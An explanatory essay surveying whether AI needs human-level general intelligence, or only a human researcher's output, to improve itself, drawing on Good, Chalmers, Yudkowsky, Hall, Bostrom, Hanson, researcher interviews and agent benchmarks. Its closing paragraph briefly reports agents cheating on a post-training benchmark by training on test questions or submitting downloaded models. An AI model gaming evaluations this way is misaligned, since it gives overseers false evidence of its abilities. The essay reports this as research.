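# Does self-improving AI need human-level general intelligence, or only the output of a human researcher?

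## What does it mean for an AI to improve itself, and what is in dispute?

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) is any contribution an AI system makes to building a better version of itself or a better successor. It becomes recursive self-improvement when each improved system is also better at producing the next improvement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at all intellectual work would design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". For decades afterwards, mostly theorists studied the subject, but companies now pursue self-improvement as an engineering goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

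People disagree about how capable an AI must be before such a loop can start. Some think it must match humans across the whole range of thought, while others think it only needs to produce as much usable research as a human researcher does, by whatever means.

### How a new model comes about

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A company trains the model by feeding it huge quantities of text and other data while a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. A long first stage, pre-training, gives the model broad knowledge. Later stages, together called post-training, prepare it for use, for instance by rewarding it when the code it writes passes a test. AI research and development (AI R&D) is all the work of making better AI systems, including choosing ideas, writing code,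 running experiments and judging results.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is the research group Epoch AI's attempt to list that work task by task, modeled on a US database that economists use to break jobs into their parts. The list has more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

Deciding means choosing what to work on and where to spend money and computing power, for example whether a promising post-training recipe deserves a trial at full scale. In the design phase, a researcher turns that choice into a plan, such as an experiment to show whether the recipe itself or merely the extra data produced the gain. Building covers code and datasets. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports the findings of an expert workshop, mentions an employee at a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to generate about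 a thousand practice environments for training future models. Staff then run experiments and training, watching for faults as they appear and correcting the run. Analysis might mean finding out why the new model did badly on a standard test. Communication can be as simple as a memo on the main lessons, which colleagues read before they decide what to try next.

These phases do not take equal time. Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described forming hypotheses as quick and implementation as slow, but both as crucial. So an AI could take over most of the hours in a research project and still leave people with an essential part. Much of the dispute is about how much that remaining part matters.

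The list also describes research as people do it. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need memos if they can share findings another way, and that they might make progress in ways very different from those of a human laboratory. So a system that does badly at some of the sixty tasks could be closer to doing AI research than its scores suggest.

### Helping to train a successor

Self-improvement in AI today seldom means a program rewriting its own source code, partly because a model's abilities are stored in its weights, which nobody can read and edit line by line like instructions. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a code editor, to work through a task in many steps with little supervision. It depends on a harness, the surrounding layer of instructions, tools and stored notes, which can be rewritten. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, treat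 changes to the harness as the most concrete case of an agent rewriting itself.

Inside AI companies, self-improvement is usually more indirect. A model writes training code, generates practice data or monitors training runs, and the model that replaces it benefits. The programmer Simon Willison, who keeps a running file of news on recursive self-improvement, describes it as AI systems helping to train their successors (Willison, 2026).

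Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reasonably asks what the "self" refers to. The model that improves is usually different from the one that did the work, and people, chips and several generations of software all contribute. But whether progress speeds up hardly depends on who or what makes the improvements. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes, AI could change the pace of its own development without any single system redesigning itself.

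"Self-improvement" has looser and stricter meanings, which causes confusion. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same vocabulary applied to models that revise their own drafts, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. Revising a draft doesn't change the model, so that case can be left aside here. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it has not reached that point. A broader meaning allows people to stay involved, provided one gain makes the next easier to get.

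Repetition alone does not meet that condition. A program can raise a test score a hundred times by the same method without becoming any better at improving. Wen (2026) makes this distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey that shares its main title with the one by Chen and colleagues. Wen found a few studies in which systems did get better at producing their later updates, in limited settings, but none that established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

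### Generality or throughput

Human-level general intelligence is the ability to do roughly the full range of human mental work about as well as people do. What may be called the generality view holds that AI matters to its own development only once it has reached that level, because research draws on nearly everything a mind can do. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from Epoch AI, argues that, besides reasoning, most of a researcher's tasks require acting independently, handling images and other media as well as text, and keeping track of a long piece of work. An AI that could do the entire job could therefore do most other jobs too.

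That argument is narrower than the generality view because it is about a researcher's entire job. It gives a reason to expect the complete replacement of researchers to arrive together with broad ability, but no reason to think that a less general system would contribute nothing before then.

On the throughput view, a self-improving AI needs only to match a human researcher's throughput, meaning the amount of usable research produced in a given time. It can have any range of abilities, and it can reach that throughput through any mix of skill, speed, hours and copies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe how this might happen, with many copies of an automated researcher running in parallel, around the clock and much faster than people, for as long as there is computing power to run them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that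 hundreds of thousands or even millions of artificial research assistants would make a negligible difference.

This is an appeal to plausibility, and it depends heavily on what counts as "usable". A thousand experiments that nobody can learn from add nothing to throughput, even if machines ran them with few resources.

The two views lead to different conclusions only if a system can match a researcher's output without matching a researcher's abilities. That would be impossible if every worthwhile project contained some step, such as recognising that an approach is a dead end, that requires a general mind and that no amount of less demanding work can replace. Matching the output would then require general intelligence, so both views would imply that self-improving AI needs it.

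Anthropic grants that people still choose the problems, and that this choice may matter most. But it argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never acquired research taste, meaning skill at judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, each person could steer far more work than before, and Anthropic expects the acceleration to compound. Salvaggio objects that the recent gains come largely from training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, especially coding, so it does not follow that models are advancing in the other ways a self-improvement loop would need.

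Experiments have not settled the matter. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) reported two case studies, with the preliminary finding that agents could not yet carry out open-ended research by themselves. But the paper adds that the skills it measured may not be the ones holding back faster AI development, so someone can accept the result and still hold the throughput view.

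### Three bars for "minimum ability"

People disagree partly about what the ability is supposed to be enough for, and they use "the minimum" to refer to at least three different thresholds.

The lowest is **useful contribution**, where the AI makes its own development measurably faster or cheaper while people still lead it. OpenAI described roughly this situation in September 2026, writing that agents were meaningfully accelerating its research while people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

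**Parity with a researcher** is the middle bar, which an AI meets when it produces as much usable research as one human researcher. One extra researcher would make little difference at a company that employs thousands, but the bar matters because a company that has one such system can run copies of it. OpenAI says it already has an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That goes well past useful contribution, but a person still has to define the tasks, which is a large part of a researcher's job.

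The highest bar is **self-sustaining acceleration**, in which AI keeps speeding up AI progress with no growth in human staff or computing hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses this condition to define a software-driven intelligence explosion. The condition excludes new staff and hardware because a company that doubles its stock of chips and then moves faster may owe the speedup simply to the extra chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can use improved software for further research almost at once, whereas better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction.

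A hypothetical system shows how far apart the bars are. Suppose an AI can only rewrite the low-level code that controls how a chip does the arithmetic of training, and this shortens a 90-day training run by a tenth. The company saves nine days, or gets about 11% more training from the same chips in the same time. People still lead the work and development is measurably cheaper, so the system has made a useful contribution.

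The system does not reach parity with a researcher, because it cannot propose a new training method, notice that a dataset is faulty or explain a surprising result. Once the code was in good shape, even a thousand copies of the system would have nothing more to offer. The money it saves is therefore the wrong measure of parity, even though the savings might well be many times a researcher's salary.

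Self-sustaining acceleration is even further off. The next model trains faster and may be slightly better at tuning code, but a chip can do only so many operations a second. The gains shrink as the code approaches that limit, so the pace of development rises once and then levels off.

Real systems already show this sort of lopsided strength. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In April 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speed-up of real training, since it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that reducing the effort at one stage does not necessarily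 shorten the whole development cycle, so the effect on overall progress has to be measured.

Planned Obsolescence, a blog on advanced AI, draws the lines differently, defining its milestones by what would happen if a field lost all its humans or all its AIs. AI reaches "adequacy" when it could make any progress at all without humans. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would slow the field more than losing the humans would, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would speed the field up. Parity in this sense compares all AI labour with all human labour, which is a far more demanding test than comparing an AI with a single researcher. The blog estimated that AI research had probably not reached even adequacy, because agents, though clearly adding to productivity, would likely get stuck within weeks if left to themselves.

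The generality view looks weak as a claim about useful contribution, since a system that only tunes code clears that bar. It is much more plausible as a claim about the other two bars. The throughput view also has a gap, because an AI could match a researcher's output without setting off self-sustaining acceleration. Showing that the first would lead to the second takes a further argument about how much extra progress extra research produces.

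### How much warning people would have

Takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last months or less, and a slow one would last years or decades. If AI needed human-level general intelligence to contribute significantly to its own development, it would be able to do most kinds of office and professional work by the time it began improving itself. Governments and the public would therefore have had clear warning.

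Enough throughput in one field could start the loop with much less warning. Chan, Winter and colleagues think AI R&D may well be automated before most other work, because it is largely digital, has many clear measures of success and promises a large competitive advantage, and because AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. Companies also tend to use new models internally before releasing them to the public. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret and has few outward effects until the resulting systems are put into use, when their impact is suddenly very large.

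A company can miss the early stages too if it watches only for full automation. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, criticized an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI R&D could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

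## Does the original argument for an intelligence explosion require human-level intelligence?

A level of ability is sufficient for self-improvement if a machine at that level could start the process, and necessary if no machine below it could. The classic arguments for an intelligence explosion, meaning a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, are mostly about what a machine already at or above the human level could do next. At best, they show that this starting level is sufficient. They leave open whether a weaker machine would also be enough, which is the question on which the generality view and the throughput view disagree.

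### Good's argument uses one skill out of many

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the argument in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Step by step, the reasoning goes like this:

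1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

There is a gap between lines 3 and 4, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), closes the gap by supposing that people designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. Since the machine is a better designer than people are, it can design something better than that, and therefore better than itself.

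Line 1 covers everything a mind can do, including writing poetry and arguing a legal case, but the later lines use only the ability to design machines. A machine could be better than every person at designing AI systems and hopeless at all other work. It could design a better designer, which could do the same in turn, so the chain would still start.

The conclusion does change, because the successors need only be better at design. They would surpass people in that field and perhaps in no other. Good also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. That no longer follows, because a machine that is brilliant at designing AI might be useless at inventing vaccines. It could still matter a great deal to medicine if it could design another machine that was good at inventing them.

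The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, gives much the same account today. It expects AI to overtake people at every cognitive task, including AI research. It then imagines a company whose internal model outperforms its top researchers at improving AI, and only that ability drives the rest of the scenario.

None of this proves that such a lopsided machine could exist, since designing AI may take most of what a mind can do.

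Good's definition also compares the machine with any one person, but it takes many people, sharing tools and results, to build an AI system. Being slightly better than the best human designer would not be enough for a machine to out-design the whole field. It would have to be much better or very fast, or there would have to be many copies of it. Throughput therefore matters to the argument as well as intelligence.

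Speed might even make up for having no advantage in intelligence. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems of human ability design computer chips. Suppose doubling the speed of chips takes two years of the designers' own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, but the designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds four years, and none of the systems needs to be more intelligent than a person. Chalmers points out that the laws of physics would cut the series short, and factories would probably limit it much earlier, since faster thinking by the designers doesn't speed up the construction of a chip plant.

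### What has to amplify, and what has to come along with it

Chalmers's version of the argument has three steps. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. They will soon extend it to "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI+ will then lead to "AI++", which is as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. Good's reasoning supports only the last step. For the middle step, Chalmers relies on ordinary engineering. If people produced a human-level AI by some training method, they could probably improve the method. So human-level AI is a stage on the way to the explosion, and people might still be doing the work of improving AI at that point.

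The last step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% better than the one before, ability grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, and there is no explosion. Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers's defence rests on growth assumptions with too little support. The economics of research is directly relevant to this objection.

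A less familiar part of Chalmers's paper matters more for the question of generality. Some people doubt that "intelligence" names any single measurable thing, so he restates the argument without that concept, using two capacities called G and H.

The argument relies on a self-amplifying capacity, G. A system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. Chalmers's example is programming ability. Suppose the best human programmers score 100 and the best system they can make scores 110. If a programmer who is 10% better can always make systems that are at least 10% better, that system can make one that scores 121, which can make one that scores about 133. After *n* generations the score is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ. The argument requires nothing else of these systems, so they could be worse than a child at everything except programming.

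H is some other capacity that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. It grows with G only if the two are correlated, meaning that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. Among humans, mental abilities tend to be correlated, and many psychologists explain this by a common factor of general intelligence. Chalmers warns that these correlations may not hold in machines. Without them, programming ability could explode while scientific ability stayed the same, and the explosion would interest few people outside software.

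However, the correlation can be quite indirect. An excellent programming system need not be good at science, as long as better programmers are also better at creating systems that are. Chalmers suspects that enough capacities are linked in this way to make an explosion interesting, though he calls the extent of the correlation an open question.

In this version, the process does not need general ability at the start, though it may produce it. The condition on G is still demanding, since people must be able to build a system that exceeds them in G. Chalmers adds that in principle the process could start with a system far less intelligent than humans, provided it could improve itself. But the human mind is the clearest case he can find of one able to start such a process, and he says it is not obvious that any less intelligent system could.

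### Seed AI and the range below human level

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI". His mailing-list message *Re: AI* (1999) defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence for another redesign, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build new infrastructure. According to the discussion site LessWrong, a seed AI would probably start with minimal intelligence and reach the human level only after many rounds of redesign. LessWrong also classes a seed AI as a general intelligence, so in this usage a general intelligence can be below human level.

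Current models fit this description poorly because their abilities are in their weights. The definition also contains a tension, because a seed AI could be below human level overall but would still need considerable skill in computer science to understand an AI well enough to redesign it.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that Good's condition seems "sufficient, but far more than necessary", and tried to say how low the starting point could be. His main evidence is natural selection, which has no foresight or understanding, yet produced human minds through mutation, recombination and selection. By a rough estimate, this took between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human engineers have far more intelligence but make far fewer attempts. Yudkowsky thought an AI could fall between the two, making poorer changes than a computer scientist would, but many more of them.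 It could also use each improvement to look for the next one, whereas evolution did not use the *Homo erectus* brain to plan further mutations.

This is a real argument against the idea that only a human-level mind can produce one. It is a much weaker reason to expect a cheap route, because no company can afford to try 10³⁰ designs, and the example doesn't show how quickly that number falls as the searcher gets smarter.

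Yudkowsky also described how starting with limited ability could fail. A mouse trying to modify mouse brains would hardly do better than chance, and a self-improving AI of limited ability might be in the same position. People would then have to keep improving it until it could do computer science about as well as they do. Self-improvement also stalls when programmers run an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, on its own code. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) suggests that the first pass might bring a gain of 20% and the second 3%, after which the gains soon shrink to nothing.

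Yudkowsky proposed a practical upper limit on the intelligence needed for self-improvement, an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann that runs fast and does many lines of work in parallel. If such a system couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. He guessed that the true threshold was well above an improved compiler and well below this system, but stressed that he was guessing mostly from ignorance. Even the upper limit falls short of Good's ultraintelligence, since a system could be superb at computer science and still be poor at, say, charming people.

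### A threshold for improvement without limit

Von Neumann suspected such a threshold. Yampolskiy quotes his view that below a critical level of complexity, machines that build machines produce ever simpler ones, while above it the process can become explosive. Hall (2007) asks in *Self-improving AI* whether learning has a similar threshold, which Hall calls "universality", at which a program can improve itself without limit.

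Human-level intelligence might not be enough for an intelligence explosion. If people built an AI exactly as capable as they are, it could presumably build another at the same level, but a series of equally capable AIs would not be an explosion. Hall points out that being able to build an equal does not imply that either people or the AI could go on improving indefinitely.

Hall gives several reasons to doubt that universality exists. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimp-level AI. Programs that were supposed to keep learning, including the EURISKO system of the early 1980s, worked for a while and then stopped making progress. There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, which is that a learner needs some built-in bias about which patterns to expect, and a stronger bias speeds up learning but narrows what it can learn.

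Hall still thinks universality is possible because of what the scientific community has done. A single scientist has a limited memory, ages, and can become too attached to one way of thinking to see what a rival sees. But science as a whole has repeatedly abandoned its basic assumptions, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. So if people can build one human-level machine, they can build many and have them work as a community.

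Hall thinks the average human mind may be just below the threshold, because only about 1% of people become scientists or engineers. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. Hall concludes that unlimited feedback requires a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. The IQ figures are weak evidence because, as Hall concedes, the tests measure skills associated with innovation rather than innovation itself.

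This is the closest any of these writers comes to claiming that human-level intelligence is necessary, but the evidence doesn't fully support the claim. The example of a scientific community shows only that such a community can be enough for open-ended improvement. Hall allows that evolution, which involves no scientists, may be another example, and suggests that someone might find a more elegant mechanism than a community of human-scale minds. Universality is also a stricter standard than the dispute requires, because a process that stopped well above human ability would still have transformed AI research.

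Hall's emphasis on community raises a problem for the throughput view. Hall values a community because its members have different biases, so some see what others miss. A thousand copies of one model may all have the same blind spot, and then the extra labour would not provide this benefit.

### Who is doing the improving?

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) approaches the matter from another direction, by looking at where the work comes from. A reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, gives Bostrom's basic equation:

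rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. At first, nearly all the effort comes from people. The "crossover" is the point after which most of it comes from the system itself. From then on, as the system gets smarter, it contributes more effort, which makes it smarter still.

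Suppose outside researchers contribute 100 units of useful work a year to a system, and the system contributes 20 to its own improvement. If the system's contribution doubles three times, to 160, while theirs stays the same, the system has passed the crossover. The definition doesn't depend on how the contribution grew. The system may have become more intelligent, or its owner may be running eight times as many copies on work that can be divided among them.

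Bostrom nevertheless expects machines to pass the human level before the crossover, partly because human-level AI would attract interest and investment. That order makes sense if AI arrives as a single system working beside thousands of human researchers, but the definition of crossover doesn't require it.

The reading-group guide uses Google to show how far away the crossover can be. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05% of their working time and its next improvements arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback would be strong only if Google's products did nearly everything its employees rely on. By the same reasoning, an AI that is excellent at one small part of AI research can remain far from crossover indefinitely.

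### Hanson's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could ever contribute more to its own progress than the rest of the world does. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an exchange that began on their blog in 2008. Hanson opens it with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

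Hanson compares UberTool to the work of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team had the right ideas years before nearly everyone else and was working on the loop that UberTool needs. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool takes a few key insights plus "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

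Hanson later extended the case to AI. In a passage from *The Age of Em*, reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), he argues that the high-level architecture of AI systems has made only a modest difference to their performance, that each human task uses many distinct mental modules, and that a few geniuses do not account for most research progress. If he is right, there is no single component called intelligence that a small team could improve in secret. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes innovation in general the same way, as mostly many small advances with an occasional bigger one.

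Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thinks the important factor is "recursivity", the speed at which a project's output becomes an input to its own work. Engelbart's tools helped researchers but didn't change their brains. Yudkowsky says the same of history as a whole. People have benefited from farming, science and computers, but could never use those gains to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could use its gains to make all the equivalent improvements to itself, so human economic growth may be a poor guide to how fast it would improve.

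Yudkowsky also argues that countries seldom pull far ahead of others because knowledge crosses borders and those behind can easily import it. Early humans did leave chimpanzees behind, because chimpanzees could not copy human genes. He thinks a secretive AI project whose improvements worked only on its own system would be more like the early humans. However, open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared improvements, and this, together with Hanson's argument, made him take seriously a gradual takeoff spread across many projects.

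Yudkowsky has the better explanation of Engelbart's failure, since a faster way to edit documents is different from a better researcher. His reply is less convincing on whether one project could outpace everyone else, because that depends on how much the project can keep secret and how much it still needs from outside. But Hanson is arguing against an explosion inside one small team, and he could be right about that even if AI accelerated AI research across an industry.

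Hanson's picture of innovation gives some support to the throughput view. If progress consists mainly of thousands of small advances, a large number of competent artificial researchers might supply many of them, even if none were a genius. But on Hanson's account, the small advances come partly from users, who find out what works in circumstances the builders never thought of. Copies of a model inside one company would not have that experience unless the company found a way to give it to them.

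### Sufficient, but is it necessary?

| Version | A starting level that could be enough | Does it exclude a lower start? |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Far above every person at everything | No |
| Chalmers | Above people in one self-amplifying capacity | No |
| Yudkowsky | Probably below a fast, parallel von Neumann | No, though a lower start might fail |
| Hall | A community of AIs at research-scientist level | Yes, but on thin evidence |
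| Bostrom | Human level, then growth to the crossover | No |

On all three accounts, a single machine with the abilities of an average adult would need something more to set off an intelligence explosion. Chalmers requires people to extend the method that produced the machine, Bostrom requires investment to carry it to the crossover, and Hall requires the equivalent of many research scientists.

The case that human-level intelligence is necessary is weaker still. Yampolskiy mentions a view that starting the process already takes more than human ability, but he gives no argument for it. Yudkowsky's mouse scenario is more convincing, and an AI may well be unable to contribute much until it can do computer science roughly as well as people. Even then, it would need human-level ability in the work of building AI, which would amount to human-level general intelligence only if that work drew on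 nearly everything else people can do.

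## Which abilities does AI research demand?

AI research doesn't require everything people can do. A system could excel at it without being able to cook, console a friend or drive a lorry. But a job with a narrow subject can still require abilities that are useful everywhere, such as judging what is worth doing or keeping a long project on course. If AI research requires those abilities at a human level, an AI that had them could probably learn most other mental work too, and self-improving AI would in practice need human-level general intelligence.

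### The case that the job is specialized

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He describes an AI researcher's job as reading the literature, thinking of an idea, running an experiment, interpreting the result and starting again, all on a computer and without robots. He also points out that some famous advances look simple in hindsight. Residual connections, for example, which helped researchers train much deeper networks, just add a layer's input back to its output. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a one-line change that is easy to write may be very hard to pick out from the thousands that achieve nothing.

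The engineer Eric Drexler had reached a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler treats AI development as a collection of bounded tasks that separate systems can take over one by one. The whole process can then improve itself without any single agent understanding all of it. However, the pieces have to fit together, and turning a vague goal into bounded tasks is a large part of what senior researchers do.

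Chan and colleagues expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other work, partly because the companies have so much data on how they do it. They also point to how models are trained. Models have recently improved at mathematics and coding by making many attempts and learning from the ones that pass a check, which requires fast, reliable feedback. An agent doing AI research can get this feedback by changing a piece of training code, running it and measuring the effect itself, while progress in biology may have to wait for slow and costly experiments.

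So AI research may be unusually easy for a model to learn, whatever range of abilities the work requires. This seems a better argument than calling the job simple, because people can accept it without believing that researchers do little thinking.

### The case that it takes a general mind

Sceptics accept that the work happens on computers, but they doubt that the steps in Aschenbrenner's loop are as simple as their short descriptions suggest, because each can take years to learn.

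Having an idea and interpreting a result both depend on research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides it into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Taste matters because experiments use scarce computing power, and a researcher who chooses badly can waste most of it.

Ege Erdil, a co-author of the Epoch AI essay on broad automation, puts more weight on the less glamorous abilities the essay lists, such as independence. He draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find effortless are often the hardest to build into machines, perhaps because evolution has had longest to refine them. Keeping track, over three months, of what it has tried and why may be harder for an AI than solving an equation, even though the equation may feel like the hard part of research to a person.

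AI research also relies on tacit knowledge, which people have but have never written down. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organizations rely on a good deal of it, so a model cannot learn it all by reading. At an AI company, it might include knowing which warnings in a training log can usually be ignored. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they and their colleagues add that optimizing a score is not enough for an agent to choose its hypotheses or recognize that it should abandon an approach and start over.

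Anthropic replies that research taste may be one more skill that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. That is possible, but models could learn about jokes from a vast amount of text, while good records of research decisions are rarer, and it can take months to find out whether a decision was right. The tacit knowledge argument has a weakness too, since an agent that works inside a company can read its code, logs and messages, which will contain traces of much that people never wrote up.

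The sceptics also reply to Chan and colleagues that feedback is fast and clear only after someone has chosen a numerical score for the goal. A goal such as "make the model more helpful" has no score, and a model that trains only on scored tasks gets no practice at deciding what the score should measure.

### What researchers told interviewers

AI researchers are similarly divided. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* in August and September 2025, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

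Seventeen of them described roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then takes over more and more of the research. One company researcher thought a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML [machine learning] R&D". Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of the 25 thought the harder part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can already produce many ideas.

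A doctoral student explained that models might struggle to recognize exceptional research ideas because they tend to learn what is typical of their data. Most research ideas are mediocre, and a few matter enormously. Even human experts struggle to spot the exceptional ones after decades of practice.

Field and colleagues also asked which milestones would signal that AI was speeding up its own development. Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews. One professor proposed an AI writing 10,000 lines of code without an error, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, the software many researchers use to build models. Others named the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete. Five interviewees wanted a demonstration, such as an AI training a medium-sized language model almost unaided. The doctoral student wanted to see an AI propose a new approach to post-training and verify that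 it works on a model with about 30 billion weights.

Two of the proposed milestones fit the two sides of the dispute especially well. A company researcher proposed a threshold in one ability, a "bootstrapping level" that a model reaches once it can evaluate and rank its own answers. After that, human time would no longer limit progress. A start-up founder's milestone is close to the generality view. The founder would look for models to become less "spiky", meaning more even in their abilities, and reasoned that an uneven model gets stuck wherever it is weak, while an even one could improve itself in every way it needed.

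The researchers' views differed most sharply by workplace. Most of those at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

Company researchers see unreleased systems, but they work for firms that benefit from high expectations. Academics told the interviewers that their own culture rewards scepticism, and one said people who raise the subject risk looking like cranks. The sample was small and far from random, and Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

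### Agents can do most of the engineering

The interviews took place before most of the relevant tests. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet made public. One question was about controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. For each paper, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate credit for experiments.

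The agents did essentially all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one technical fault, a known bug in the agent software. Before seeing any results, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The evidence for agents' ability is strongest in engineering, but they have not mastered all of it. In the reports that companies publish with new models, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem but seldom solve complex debugging problems (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but only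 about a quarter of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

### Judgement on well-specified problems

Agents have also shown some research judgement, mostly on problems that people had defined for them. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could carry out post-training by themselves. Each agent received a small open model, a test to prepare it for, and ten hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. The agent had to find its own data and write its own training code. The benchmark used four of these models and seven tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice.

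In March 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Versions post-trained by the models' own developers scored 51.1%. The agent's gain is less impressive given that the original models reached 18.1% without any training when the prompt included a few worked examples. Stronger agents have come out since then.

AI agents sometimes beat professionals when the target is narrow. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google used far more computing power, but it was building a general-purpose assistant, while the agent only had to do well on one test.

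Rank and colleagues also published a log in which an agent handled the technical work but planned badly. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to improve a model's coding but started a training run that would have taken nearly fifteen. The run timed out after almost six hours. The agent then cut the data to about a tenth, trained again, and eventually raised the score from 0 to 37%. Some other agents cheated, for instance by training on the test questions or submitting a finished model they had downloaded.

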